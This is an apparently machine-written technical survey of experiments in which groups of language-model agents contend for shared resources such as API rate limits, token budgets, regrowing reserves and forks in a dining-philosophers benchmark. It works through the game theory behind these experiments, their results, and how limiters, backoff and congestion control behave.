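# Testbeds in which language-model agents contend for real shared resources

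## What counts as contention for a real resource

A language model is a program that reads and writes text. A *language-model agent* is a language model that other software runs in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and some tools, carries out the action specified in the model's output, and feeds the result back as text until the job ends. People use agents to write code, analyse data and run experiments, and they often start several at once. Those agents usually share an account, machine or budget, and eventually there is not enough for all of them.

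Researchers want to know what a group of agents does when a shared resource runs short. Most of their experiments so far only simulate the shortage. A prompt describes a scarce resource, the agents state their choices, and a script works out who wins. In a smaller and newer group of testbeds, the agents share a resource with a real limit, so some of their requests fail or have to wait.

### Agents, rate limits and token budgets

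The *harness* is the software around the model. It passes text to the model, runs the tool calls, and handles errors and retries, so it often controls whether an error from a failed request reaches the model. The usual example is a coding agent such as Claude Code, which gives a model access to a developer's files and command line. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) puts one working session with such a tool at 50,000 to 500,000 tokens, spread over dozens of calls to the model. A token is a chunk of text, very roughly four characters long, and providers meter and bill in tokens. The calls go through the provider's API, the interface through which programs send requests.

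Providers protect that interface with a *rate limit*, a cap on the requests or tokens they will accept in a given time. *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (2026), a study of how to schedule agents' work, uses a pool of 40,000 tokens and 30 requests per minute for three Anthropic models, which is stricter than Anthropic's real rules. Reaching either cap blocks further requests. An agent sending 8,000 tokens at a time uses up the token allowance on its fifth request, with 25 requests left. The next request gets error code 429 ("too many requests").

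A *token budget* is a fixed quantity of tokens that one or more agents may consume. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) sets a budget of five million tokens per run and weights tokens by what they cost to serve. An output token counts twice as much as a fresh input token, and an input token that the provider has already processed and cached counts a tenth as much. If a fresh input token counts as one, then a million output tokens, two million fresh input tokens and ten million cached ones use up the whole budget. Unlike a rate limit, a token budget does not recover if everyone waits a minute.

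*Contention* begins when requests to a resource exceed what it can serve, so that one agent's use reduces another's. It can occur even when total demand is not too large. On 15 April 2026, Agyemang and colleagues ran eleven Claude Code agents on one Anthropic account key, and three failed with broken connections and server errors. The team judged that the service could have handled all eleven one after another.

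### Four kinds of set-up

Suppose twenty agents each need to make one call to a service that can handle ten calls at once. An experimenter can stage this in four ways, which differ in what computes the outcome, whether anything can run out, and who is affected when it does.

In a *described game*, each agent might read that twenty agents share a service with room for ten, and that it must answer CALL or WAIT. A script counts the answers and assigns points. No agent actually calls a service, and nothing can run out. The script's writer decided beforehand what happens if eleven or twenty agents answer CALL, and an agent can only choose one of the two answers.

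A testbed can also give each agent a tool that requests a slot. A program behind the tool stores the number of free slots, subtracts one for each request it accepts, and returns "busy" when none are left. This gives the agents much more to do, since they can check the status, wait, try again, and perhaps message one another or cancel one another's requests. But the slots are a *simulated resource* because they are still only a number in a program. The experimenter can reset that number at will, and the simulated clock can be paused while twenty models generate their responses.

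An *enforced resource* is a working system inside a closed environment. For example, the experimenter configures a small server to hold ten connections, and the eleventh request is refused or waits in a queue for real seconds. The server itself produces the outcome, so nobody has to specify in advance what overload looks like. A status check is also a request, so an agent that checks constantly uses up the capacity it is checking. Connections can hang and retries can accumulate, but all the damage stays inside the experiment.

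Finally, the twenty agents can call a commercial provider through one ordinary account. This is a *live service*, a production system that has other users and whose capacity and rules the experimenter does not control. Other customers' traffic varies, and the provider may refuse a call for reasons unrelated to the twenty agents. Every call costs money, and if the agents flood the service, other customers may also have to wait.

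*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls a sandbox *permeable* to the extent that events inside it can influence the outside, and events outside can influence it. Leakage outward is a safety problem, and leakage inward spoils the measurement. An experiment can enforce limits on a resource and still be permeable. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, ten agents train models on one closed cluster of 64 graphics processors (GPUs). Each agent may hold up to 16 at a time, so they would need 160 for all of them to reach that limit at once. Yet every agent also has access to the public internet.

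A live service can also be too plentiful for agents to contend over. The AI Village, which Kozobarich followed as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, gives agents their own computers along with a group chat, email and Google Docs. These services are live, but a handful of agents writing documents are very unlikely to exhaust Google's capacity.

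### The theory

Economists call a resource *common-pool* when it is hard to keep users out and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. Fisheries are the textbook case. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to cloud computing, where one customer who hoards tokens makes the others queue. Some common pools also regrow. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) has four agents draw on a shared energy reserve, where taking too much now leaves less to regrow from, and varies how fast the reserve refills.

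The standard model of crowding, as opposed to depletion, is the *congestion game*, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. Each player chooses among several resources, and how well a resource serves its users depends on how many players chose it. Rosenthal proved that every such game has at least one *equilibrium*, meaning an arrangement in which no player gains by switching alone, where players don't randomize their choices.

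The *price of anarchy* measures how wasteful an equilibrium can be. It is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. The oldest example is Arthur Pigou's, from 1920. A thousand drivers choose between a wide road that always takes one minute and a narrow road that takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it. If all thousand take the narrow road, each trip takes a minute, nobody gains by switching, and the total is 1,000 driver-minutes. If half take the wide road instead, the total falls to 500 + 250 = 750, the lowest possible. The price of anarchy is therefore 1,000/750, or about 1.33. This ratio applies only at equilibrium, which language-model agents may never reach, so their total cost can exceed that of the worst equilibrium.

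The *El Farol problem* concerns how people would reach an equilibrium. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, based it on a bar in Santa Fe with popular Irish music nights. In the version taught in Complexity Explorer's online course, a hundred people want to go, about sixty fit comfortably, and everyone would rather stay home than be in a crowded bar. No forecast can be right if everybody shares it. For example, if everyone expects a quiet night, everyone goes and the bar is packed.

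*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) describes the El Farol bar problem to language models as a game. Each of N agents knows N and the capacity C, and answers Go or Stay. An agent earns +1 for going if at most C agents go, or for staying if more than C go, and otherwise earns −1. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) places the bar in a simulated space where the agents can also talk to each other.

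One measure that recurs throughout this literature is the *share of the optimum*, the value a group achieved divided by the most that the same capacity could have yielded. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents send jobs to two servers, one that can complete six jobs in a round and one that can complete two. If m agents choose the larger server and b choose the smaller, the group completes min(m, 6) + min(b, 2) jobs. Nine agents can therefore complete at most eight jobs. If all nine choose the larger server, they complete six, which is 75% of the optimum, and leave the other server idle.

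The share depends on what happens under overload, and a described game can get this wrong. If each of the twenty agents tosses a fair coin to decide whether to call for one of the ten slots, more than ten will call in about 41% of rounds. Under the El Farol rule, every caller in those rounds loses. With the same agent behavior, a limiter that serves ten callers and refuses the rest fills an average of 9.1 of its ten slots, or 91% of the optimum. But an overloaded machine can also slow down so much that it serves nobody, so neither rule is right for every resource.

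Measuring performance against the optimum also requires knowing the optimum. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) computes it exactly for a shared token budget by checking every combination of jobs that would fit, which is possible because the experimenters set each job's size and value. On a live service, nobody outside the provider knows the capacity at a given moment, so the optimum is a guess. The paper therefore also uses a more practical baseline, the *coordinator*, which is a single agent that serves every user and faces the same resource as a team of separate agents.

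A group can do well in total while one member takes everything. *Jain's fairness index*, from Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, captures this in one number. If n users receive amounts x, the index is

(sum of x)² / (n × sum of x²).

Suppose four agents share twenty calls and receive 10, 6, 4 and 0. The square of the sum is 20² = 400. The squares add up to 100 + 36 + 16 + 0 = 152, and four times that is 608. The index is 400/608, or about 0.66. It would be 1 if each agent received five calls, and 0.25, the lowest possible value for four agents, if one agent received all twenty. When some users receive equal shares and the rest receive nothing, the index is the fraction of users who receive a share. In the inventors' example, twenty dollars is divided among a hundred people so that ten get two dollars each and the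 rest get nothing, and the index is 10%.

The index depends on what x is chosen to measure. Jain and his colleagues suggest several options, including the fraction of each user's demand that was met. If the four agents had wanted 20, 12, 8 and 10 calls, those fractions would be 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the index for the same allocation would rise to 0.75. A fair allocation can also be inefficient. If each of the four agents gets one call and the other sixteen go unused, the index is 1, its maximum.

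### Where the studies sit

An experiment can give agents tools without giving them a real resource to contend for. In the token-budget environment of *Worse Together*, agents use a set of commands to control a simulated computing cluster. They can start, shrink and cancel jobs, including other people's. In one scenario, a policy file allows 100 million output tokens for the night and 400,000 a minute, but the jobs need 288 million. The jobs never run. The harness stores the figures and moves a simulated clock, and another language model writes the reply when an agent makes a tool call that the harness has no answer for. The 429 (rate-limit) errors in *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* also come from a simulator rather than a provider.

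Some cases are mixed. Another environment in *Worse Together* has agents race to merge changes into a shared code repository before a deadline, with real code and tests but simulated time. Some other studies are borderline because agents only name a choice, but a program carries the state of the resource from round to round. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) does this with the dining philosophers, an old computer science puzzle in which each person at a round table needs two forks and shares them with the neighbours. The two servers in Ezaki and colleagues' study are a borderline case of the same kind.

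Enforced resources are rarer. *ToolSched* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) runs agents' tasks together on one machine with 4 GB of memory. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a job queue with finite bandwidth. It also includes a server on which three agents must carry out mutually incompatible instructions, so they contend for control of the machine rather than for its capacity.

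| Study | What the agents share | Kind of set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mori and Johnson | A capacity of C units per round | Described game |
| *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* | Room in a bar | Between described and simulated |
| Hasan and BusiReddyGari | Forks at a table | Between described and simulated |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | An energy reserve that regrows | Between described and simulated |
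| Ezaki and colleagues | Two servers of unequal capacity | Between described and simulated |
| Paliskara and colleagues | A token budget, a clinic calendar, group orders, a merge queue | Simulated resource; real code and tests in the merge queue |
| *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* | Providers' rate limits | Simulated resource, for comparing schedulers |
| Zou and colleagues | Memory and processor time on one machine | Enforced resource |
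| Anthropic | A job queue; control of one server | Enforced resource |
| Huang and colleagues | A cluster of 64 GPUs | Enforced resource, with internet access |
| Agyemang and colleagues | One account key at a model provider | Live service; follow-up tests use a working limiter and scripted clients |

The mock server in the last row, built by Agyemang and colleagues, really does refuse requests, but the clients calling it follow a fixed script and no language model makes any decisions. The tests therefore provide evidence about servers and retries, but not about how agents choose.

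Most of the rows omit a resource that the studies depend on, the model provider's own API. Even a game whose resources exist only in description has to call a model for every move, and those calls can run into real limits. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between agents, retried each refused call up to ten times with growing pauses. Across 950 games, one model still failed to get through twenty times, and the researchers dropped the affected rounds. Paliskara and colleagues, whose agents contended for simulated tokens, likewise discarded episodes in which a model call failed four times in a row, mostly because of rate limits or overload at the provider. In one condition, with Claude Sonnet 5 and teams of four users, provider errors removed 120 of 200 episodes.

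## What agents do when the resource is only described

In games where the resource is only described, agents often crowd the resource, use it up or block one another, and they sometimes do worse than players who choose at random. The results change a great deal with the wording of the prompt and the order of moves.

### Crowding

In Mori and Johnson's capacity game, three or four agents compete for one or two units of a resource each round. Each agent answers Go or Stay, with a confidence level and a short reason. It then learns how many agents went, whether its choice won, and its payoff. It also sees attendance for the last five to ten rounds. The small models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the large ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many prompts added a personality, such as cautious, contrarian or optimistic.

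Mori and Johnson compare these agents with players who each go for the resource at random with probability C/N, where C is the number of units and N is the number of players, so that on average C players go. With four players and two units, each player goes with probability 1/2, and three or more go in 31.25% of rounds, overloading the resource. The small models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and the large models in 72.5%.

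Coin-flipping is a harsh standard for agents prompted to maximise their own payoff. If the other three players flip coins, an agent wins half the time by going (when at most one of the others goes) and one time in eight by staying (when all three go), so it does better by going more often than a coin would. Self-interested players reach equilibrium when each goes about 65% of the time, which overloads the resource in about 57% of rounds. The small models were therefore close to equilibrium, and only the large models overshot it.

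Model size may not explain the result, because the 43 runs also differ in group size, capacity, personality and the method of adding randomness. Mori and Johnson warn that these differences may have affected the comparison. Personality alone had a large effect. When three large-model agents shared one unit of capacity, cautious groups overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, agents who believed that patterns repeat in 81%, and optimists in 89%.

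Mori and Johnson also sorted all 154 agents into three types with a clustering algorithm:

| Type | Share of agents | Rounds in which they went | Rounds in which they joined an overload | Longest wait for a unit, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% | 73.7% | 35.0 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | 20.6% | 10.6 rounds |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | 18.3% | 73.5 rounds |

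The Aggressive agents did best, despite the name. The types partly reflect the prompts, since 58% of the cautious agents turned out Conservative and 73% of the optimists Opportunistic. The types also fit poorly with the headline overload rate of 72.5%. Four agents overload two units only when at least three of them try to use them, so at that rate the average agent joined an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But 19 of the 20 large-model agents in one set of four-agent runs count as Aggressive, a type that joined an overload in only 20.6% of rounds. The 72.5% and 20.6% figures can't both be right unless they come from different runs.

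The explanation that Mori and Johnson favour is that similar models reason alike and therefore move together. If N agents each go with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of the number who go is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The optimists overloaded the resource because each of them nearly always went. Even a small correlation between agents' choices also makes extreme rounds more common, but the optimists' choices were almost uncorrelated.

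*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) provides better evidence of herding. It uses the *minority game*, in which eleven agents each choose side A or side B, and those on the less crowded side win. Winners score +1 and losers −1. Each agent sees its total score and, for each of the last three rounds, the winning side and its own choice and payoff. The groups were mixtures of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

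Most players lose in each round of this game, so eleven players who choose by coin flip lose about 0.25 points each per round. Eleven Flash-Lite agents lost about the same, 0.26, but eleven Pro agents lost 0.40. The correlation between the Pro agents' choices was 0.16, which by the formula above multiplies the variance by 2.6. A single Pro agent playing with ten Flash-Lite agents did slightly better than the Flash-Lite agents. When six Pro agents played with five Flash-Lite agents, the Pro agents lost 0.46 per round and the Flash-Lite agents lost 0.13.

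Chong and colleagues then added one line to every prompt, giving each agent a private random number that it could use or ignore. This reduced the correlation in two of the three mixtures with several Pro agents, but it did not restore the Pro agents' advantage. The study is a pilot, with one to three runs of each mixture and 50 scored rounds per run.

How scarce the resource is may matter too. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, ran the capacity game with seven agents (N) and between one and six units (C). When there were fewer than four units, players who went at random with probability C/N caused the fewest overloads. With four or more, groups of different models that adapted to their results did best. But the models were tiny (124 to 410 million parameters) and only predicted the next number in a list of past attendances. A program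 turned each prediction into a probability of going, and a hand-written rule did the adapting. A program also added up the agents' choices and nothing ran out, although Johnson describes them as competing for "real resources".

### Deadlock

DPBench, the dining-philosophers benchmark of Hasan and BusiReddyGari, tests whether agents block one another. Five copies of one model act as the philosophers. At each step, an agent can grab its left fork, grab its right fork, release whatever it holds, or wait. It sees the state of its two forks and how many meals it has eaten. An agent that holds both forks eats a meal, and the forks become free. If two agents grab the same fork, the lower-numbered agent gets it.

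A run lasts at most 30 steps. It counts as a deadlock if at any step all the forks are taken and nobody has two, or if the 30 steps run out before everyone has eaten enough. Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran each condition 20 or 30 times. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Player | Deadlock when all move at once | Meals per step when all move at once | Deadlock when they take turns |
|---|---|---|---|
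| Random choice | 13.3% (5–30) | 0.303 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% (11–47) | 0.446 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% (34–74) | 0.455 | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% (48–86) | 0.437 | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59–88) | 0.271 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% (74–97) | 0.146 | 0% |

Random players had the fewest deadlocks, though the gap between them and GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. The ranking by meals eaten is different. Claude's groups deadlocked in more than half their runs but still ate one and a half times as many meals as the random players. The definition of deadlock is also strict, because it counts cases where an agent could still release its fork at the next step and let a neighbour eat.

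Taking turns removed deadlock for GPT-5.2, Llama and Gemini, but it was slow. GPT-5.2's groups ate 0.115 meals per step, about a quarter of their rate when all agents moved at once. Claude did no better with turns because it waited too much. About 36% of its actions in the deadlocked runs were waits, and many of those runs ran out of time.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to fix the worst case, Gemini 2.5 Flash with all agents moving at once:

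- **Messages.** One round of messages before each move left deadlock at 86.7%. Three rounds brought it to zero in 20 runs, at four to five times as many model calls. Agents did what they had announced 76% of the time.
- **Prompt.** The standard prompt already names deadlock and asks agents to avoid it. Adding a rule that even-numbered agents reach right first and odd-numbered agents reach left first brought deadlock to zero and gave the most meals, 0.733 per step. Asking agents to predict their neighbours' moves brought it to 5%. With no stated goal, all 20 groups deadlocked and nobody ate.
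- **Memory.** Showing agents the last three or five steps made no detectable difference.
- **Group size.** With ten agents instead of five, deadlock fell from 90% to 10%. Llama's rate fell from 76.7% to 16.7%.

The number of forks alone can't explain the odd group-size result, so something else must change with the size of the table. Hasan and BusiReddyGari point out that a deadlock needs every fork to be taken at once, which is less likely with more forks. But if five agents acting independently deadlock 90% of the time, ten should still deadlock 81% of the time.

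The paper concludes that the protocol determines the outcome, not the model's capability. The claim about the protocol is well supported for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but ruling out capability goes too far, because models under the same protocol ranged from 25% to 90%.

### Depletion

A resource that regrows gives agents a reason to hold back even when there is enough for everyone today. Piatti and colleagues' GovSim (2024) showed that most groups of language-model agents fail to preserve such a resource. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied at what point this failure begins. Each of their runs lasted 24 rounds and used four copies of one model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3. They did ten runs per model in each of six conditions, for a total of 180.

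Each agent manages a household that has 7.25 kWh of surplus electricity by day and needs 10 kWh at night, though it can switch off up to 3 kWh of that demand. Every round, the agent sets four numbers: how much surplus to store in its own battery, how much to give to the shared reserve, how much to request from the reserve, and how much demand to switch off. It sees its own meters and the state of the reserve, but not what the others did or when the run will end. If requests exceed the reserve, every household gets the same fraction of its request and buys the rest from the grid at a high price.

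A reserve holding S, with capacity K, regrows each round by

r × S × (1 − S/K).

Regrowth peaks at rK/4 when the reserve is half full. The reserve starts at that level, with 30 of 60 kWh. Together, the four households fall 11 kWh short each night (4 × (10 − 7.25)). The main experiment varied only r, setting the maximum regrowth at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh per round.

The groups kept the reserve at or very near half full when regrowth could cover the 11 kWh, but all three models ran it down when regrowth could not. At 9.17 kWh, 29 of 30 groups emptied the reserve, and more than 90% of the expensive grid power came in the second half of the run.

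The groups could have avoided this. They were short by 11 − 9.17 = 1.83 kWh a round, a gap they could have closed if each household had switched off about half a kilowatt-hour of its 3 kWh of flexible demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that purely selfish players would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but at 90% would drain it about as badly as the models did. The models therefore behaved like impatient players, though the results are also consistent with poor planning or a failure to understand regrowth.

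Each agent is prompted to keep its own electricity supply going. The prompt includes a warning that heavy use lowers the reserve's future capacity, but no instruction to preserve it. More reasoning helped only Gemini, whose average shortfall below the half-full level dropped from 45.5% to 10.2% at high effort, while GPT's and Grok's did not improve.

### Buying and bidding

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), Gemini Pro agents, usually two, play games in which each names an amount. In the resource-allocation game, each agent submits a bid and receives a share of a fixed capacity in proportion to its bid. In the Cournot game, a standard model of competition over quantities, each agent decides how much to buy, and the price rises with the total. After each round the agents learn the total, so when there are two, each can work out the other's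 choice.

In one Cournot game, two agents value each unit at 15, and the price per unit equals the total they buy. If both buy 5 units, the price is 10 and each gains (15 − 10) × 5 = 25. This is a Nash equilibrium, as defined above for congestion games. If both buy only 3.75, the price falls to 7.5 and each gains about 28.1, so the equilibrium yields 89% of the optimum.

The agents' behaviour depended on the prompt. Yao and colleagues report that agents settled at the Nash equilibrium when a myopic prompt told them to maximise their profit in the current round and ignore the future, but they show no data for this. A prompt that asked for the highest total over all rounds made agents cautious, and the outcome depended on their first moves.

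A third prompt, for the resource-allocation game, led to near-optimal cooperation. It explained that if everyone lowers their bids by the same factor, everyone keeps the same share and pays less. It also advised agents to bid low, match an opponent who bids low, and punish one who doesn't. Because this prompt contains the cooperative strategy, the result mostly shows that the model can follow that strategy. Yao and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that agents tend to cooperate when they get the chance.

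In the Cournot game, two agents started at 5 units each and made small concessions until they reached 3.75 each by the fifth round. Cooperation broke down as the last round approached. When more than two agents played and saw only the total output, their play became erratic, even though the total is all an agent needs to work out its most profitable reply.

### What described games do well

The main advantage of these games is that the experimenter can calculate the right answer. Mori and Johnson know exactly how often coin-flippers overload the resource, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could show that some policy would have saved the reserve. Without that proof, an empty reserve might only mean that the task was impossible.

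These experiments are also easy to repeat. Chong and colleagues made 31,900 model calls with no failed requests. Johnson's full set of experiments, with 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity, takes about 90 minutes on one modest graphics processor.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked each of three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, for a strategy only once. The model described the strategy in words and then turned it into a short program, and the programs played each other in groups of up to 256. In each of 20 rounds, a program received the number of players that had cooperated and output a move, either cooperate or defect.

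One of the three games Willis and colleagues used was a shared resource that regrows. They simulated users who copy whichever model and instructions, selfish or collective, earn more. On a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%), groups of four ended at 91% and groups of 64 at 15%. Testing hundreds of agents this way would be very expensive if each agent had to call a model for every move.

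Finally, the experimenter can change one variable and hold the rest constant. In the energy game, only the regrowth rate differs between the break-even condition and the first scarce one. For each of the three models, every scarce run had a larger shortfall than every break-even run, so there is little doubt that the regrowth rate caused the difference. Not every experiment of this kind is so well controlled, as the 43 runs of the capacity game show.

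### What they fix in advance

The drawback of this control is that the experimenter decides beforehand what agents can do. An agent always picks one of two answers or four actions, or fills in a few numbers within set limits. In the energy game, a household may not request more than its unmet demand, so no agent can hoard the reserve. The prompt usually states the capacity too, although in Ezaki and colleagues' two-server experiment agents had to notice an increase themselves.

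Each agent also gets one move per round, and all agents share the same rounds. The script waits for every answer, so faster models have no advantage. An agent that fails to get a unit can't try again until the next round. The prompt includes information about the resource, so checking the resource doesn't use any of it. Some of this comes from the original bar problem, which, as *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* points out, assumes that everyone always wants to go and that all decide at once.

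In these experiments, agents can affect one another only by using the resource or, in some versions, by sending messages. A dining philosopher can't take a fork out of a neighbour's hand, and a household can't cancel another's request or drain its battery. The experiments can therefore reveal greed or poor coordination, but not sabotage.

The result also depends on how the script handles a shortage. In the capacity game, for example, everyone who went loses, while in the energy game every household gets the same fraction of its request.

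Willis and colleagues defend the simplification. Their motivating example is a rate-limited API shared by many AI assistants, which they reduce to a choice between restraint and heavy use. They argue that "the challenge is what to do, not how to operate the API." On a working API, though, deciding what to do is hard to separate from operating the API. An agent that immediately retries every refused call takes capacity from the others, even if its harness makes the retries without a decision by the model.

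## How a testbed makes a resource scarce

An experimenter makes agents run into a real limit by putting a limiter between them and the resource. Model providers use the same kinds of limiters to protect their services, so a testbed can often use off-the-shelf software. Limiters differ in what they count, whether they reject or delay excess requests, and what they return to the caller.

| Device | What gets through | What happens to the rest | What the caller gets back |
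|---|---|---|---|
| Token bucket | Requests that find a permit in the bucket | Refusal | Error 429, often with a waiting time |
| Sliding window | Requests, until the count for the last minute (or other period) reaches the limit | Refusal | Error 429, often with a waiting time |
| Concurrency cap | Requests, until a set number are in progress | Refusal or delay | Error 429 or 503, or just a slower answer |
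| Queue | Every request, in turn, until the queue is full | Delay, then refusal | A slower answer, then error 503 |
| Processor quota | Computation, up to a share of each short time slice | A pause until the next slice | A slower program |
| Memory quota | Data, up to a fixed size | The operating system usually kills the program | A dead program |
| Bandwidth shaping | Data, at a fixed rate | Delay, and loss if the buffer overflows | A slower transfer |

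### Buckets and windows

A *token bucket* is a rate limiter that holds permits, which engineers call tokens, though they are not the chunks of text that models read. The bucket starts full and refills at a steady rate. Each request uses one permit, or more if the limiter accounts for request size, and fails with a 429 error if too few remain. Anthropic's API documentation, *Rate limits*, describes a limiter of this type. The API's 429 errors often include a Retry-After header, which gives the number of seconds to wait, and other headers give the number of requests and text tokens remaining.

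A *sliding window* limiter looks back over a fixed period. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, defines one that admits a request at time t if

N(t) < L,

where N(t) is the number of requests accepted in the last W seconds and L is the limit. A *fixed window* instead sets the count back to zero at regular times. It is simpler, but a limit of ten per ten seconds then lets through ten requests just before a reset and ten more just after it.

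A bucket can admit more requests than a window with the same nominal limit. If a bucket holds L permits and refills at L per minute, it can admit L requests at once and another L over the following minute, while a window would admit only the first L. *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* proves that any schedule allowed by the window is also allowed by the bucket, provided the bucket starts full. A testbed that imitates Anthropic's bucket with a window is therefore safe, but it can be up to twice as strict as the bucket.

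Providers also apply several limits at once. Anthropic meters requests, input tokens and output tokens separately, and it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. It also has *ramp limits*, which cap how fast an account's token use can grow, so a burst of requests can trigger a 429 error even when the account is below its main limits. Twenty agents that start together could easily cause such a burst.

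### Twenty agents and ten permits

Suppose twenty agents each need one successful request to finish a job. They share a bucket that holds ten permits and refills at one permit per second. All twenty call at second 0, so ten succeed and ten get a 429 error. Those ten retry every second until they succeed. At second 1 there is one permit for ten requests, at second 2 there is one for nine, and the last agent gets in at second 10.

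The retries add up to 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55, so the twenty jobs take 75 requests. The jobs finish no sooner than if the agents had taken turns and sent 20 requests, because the bucket gains one permit a second no matter how often the agents send requests.

A sliding window could replace the bucket, allowing ten requests per ten seconds and counting refused attempts too. If the same ten agents retry every second, the last ten seconds soon always contain about 100 attempts, ten times the limit, so the limiter refuses every new request. If all ten agents stopped for ten seconds, it would admit their next requests all at once.

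| What the ten refused agents do | Bucket | Window that counts refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Retry every second | 75 requests, done at 10 s | Never done |
| Wait 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 s between tries | 49 requests, done at 15 s | 70 requests, done at 31 s |
| Take turns from the start | 20 requests, done at 10 s | 20 requests, done at about 10 s |

The second limiter is plausible. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* warns that unsuccessful requests count towards its per-minute limits. Farkiani, Liu and Crowley's *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025) says that most limiters count them to deter misuse. But the permanent lockout requires a sliding window, because a fixed window would admit all ten agents at its next reset.

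A testbed's designer therefore has to decide whether refused requests count against the limit, and the choice can change which behaviour looks harmful. In *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits*, Kosorin, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) built a mock API that does not count them, and they note that this makes their figures for wasted retries a lower bound.

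### Caps, queues and quotas

A *concurrency cap* limits the number of requests in progress, so the rate it allows depends on how long each request takes. A cap of five allows 100 three-second requests a minute, but only 50 six-second requests. Agents that send longer prompts or ask for longer answers leave less capacity for the others, even if they make no more requests.

A *queue* makes excess work wait. Agents can flood it, as they did with the job queue in Anthropic's multiagent experiments. Until the queue is full, callers get slower answers but no error, and they may give up and send the same request again.

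On a shared machine, the operating system enforces the limits. A processor quota gives a container (an isolated environment for running programs) a fixed amount of processor time in each short period, typically a tenth of a second. A container limited to two cores gets 0.2 seconds of processor time per period, and if it uses that up, it pauses until the next one. If a container exceeds its memory quota, the system usually kills a program in it rather than pausing the container, because a program can't keep running without the data it is using.

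*Bandwidth shaping* holds data in a buffer and releases it at a set rate. At 10 megabytes a second, a 100-megabyte download takes ten seconds, or twenty if two agents download at once and share the link equally. Like a processor quota, a shaper returns no error code, so an agent can't easily tell a crowded link from a slow website.

### Backoff, jitter and congestion control

The usual response to a refusal is *exponential backoff*, in which the wait doubles after each failure. Clients that fail together then also retry together, so engineers add *jitter*, a random extra delay. HiveMind, the request scheduler of Agyemang and colleagues, waits

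d = min(d_max, d_base × 2^k + U)

seconds before retry k, where k starts at zero and U is a random number between 0 and d_base. With a base of one second, the first wait is between one and two seconds, the next between two and three, and the one after that between four and five. Brooker, in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, a 2015 Amazon engineering post, recommended the combination, and most of Amazon's client libraries now support it.

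These waits can affect an agent's score. The harness in *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a system that generates test environments for agents, retries failed model calls up to five times. The first wait is two to four seconds and each later one is twice as long, for a total of 30 to 60 seconds. A task that runs for more than 300 seconds scores zero, so throttling by the provider can distort the results even when the agent makes no mistake.

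Independent backoff still wastes many requests. In *DAG-Aware Request Scheduling for LLM Agent Workloads Under External Rate Limits*, a Stanford course project, Yalcinkaya, Henriksson and De ran 30 sessions of 11 calls each on a live OpenAI model. They put their own limiter in front of the model and, in one set of runs, set it to 20 requests a minute. Sessions that backed off independently received 1,798 refusals for 330 calls, compared with about 300 when all sessions shared a queue.

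The refusals added little time. When sessions started at regular intervals, they averaged 745 seconds with backoff and 729 with a first-come, first-served queue. When they started in bursts, backoff was faster, at 601 seconds against 648. Giving priority in the queue to sessions with the fewest calls outstanding saved much more time, cutting the average to 479 seconds with regular starts and 421 with bursts.

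Backoff only decides when to retry one request. *Additive-increase/multiplicative-decrease* (AIMD) control, which comes from internet traffic management, adjusts how much a client sends overall. HiveMind applies it to c, the number of requests it allows in progress:

- if average latency is at or below a target, c becomes min(C_max, c + α);
- if latency is above the target, or a request fails, c becomes max(C_min, β × c).

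Both α and β are 0.5 by default. One error at eight concurrent requests cuts the limit to four, and it takes eight good updates to get back to eight.

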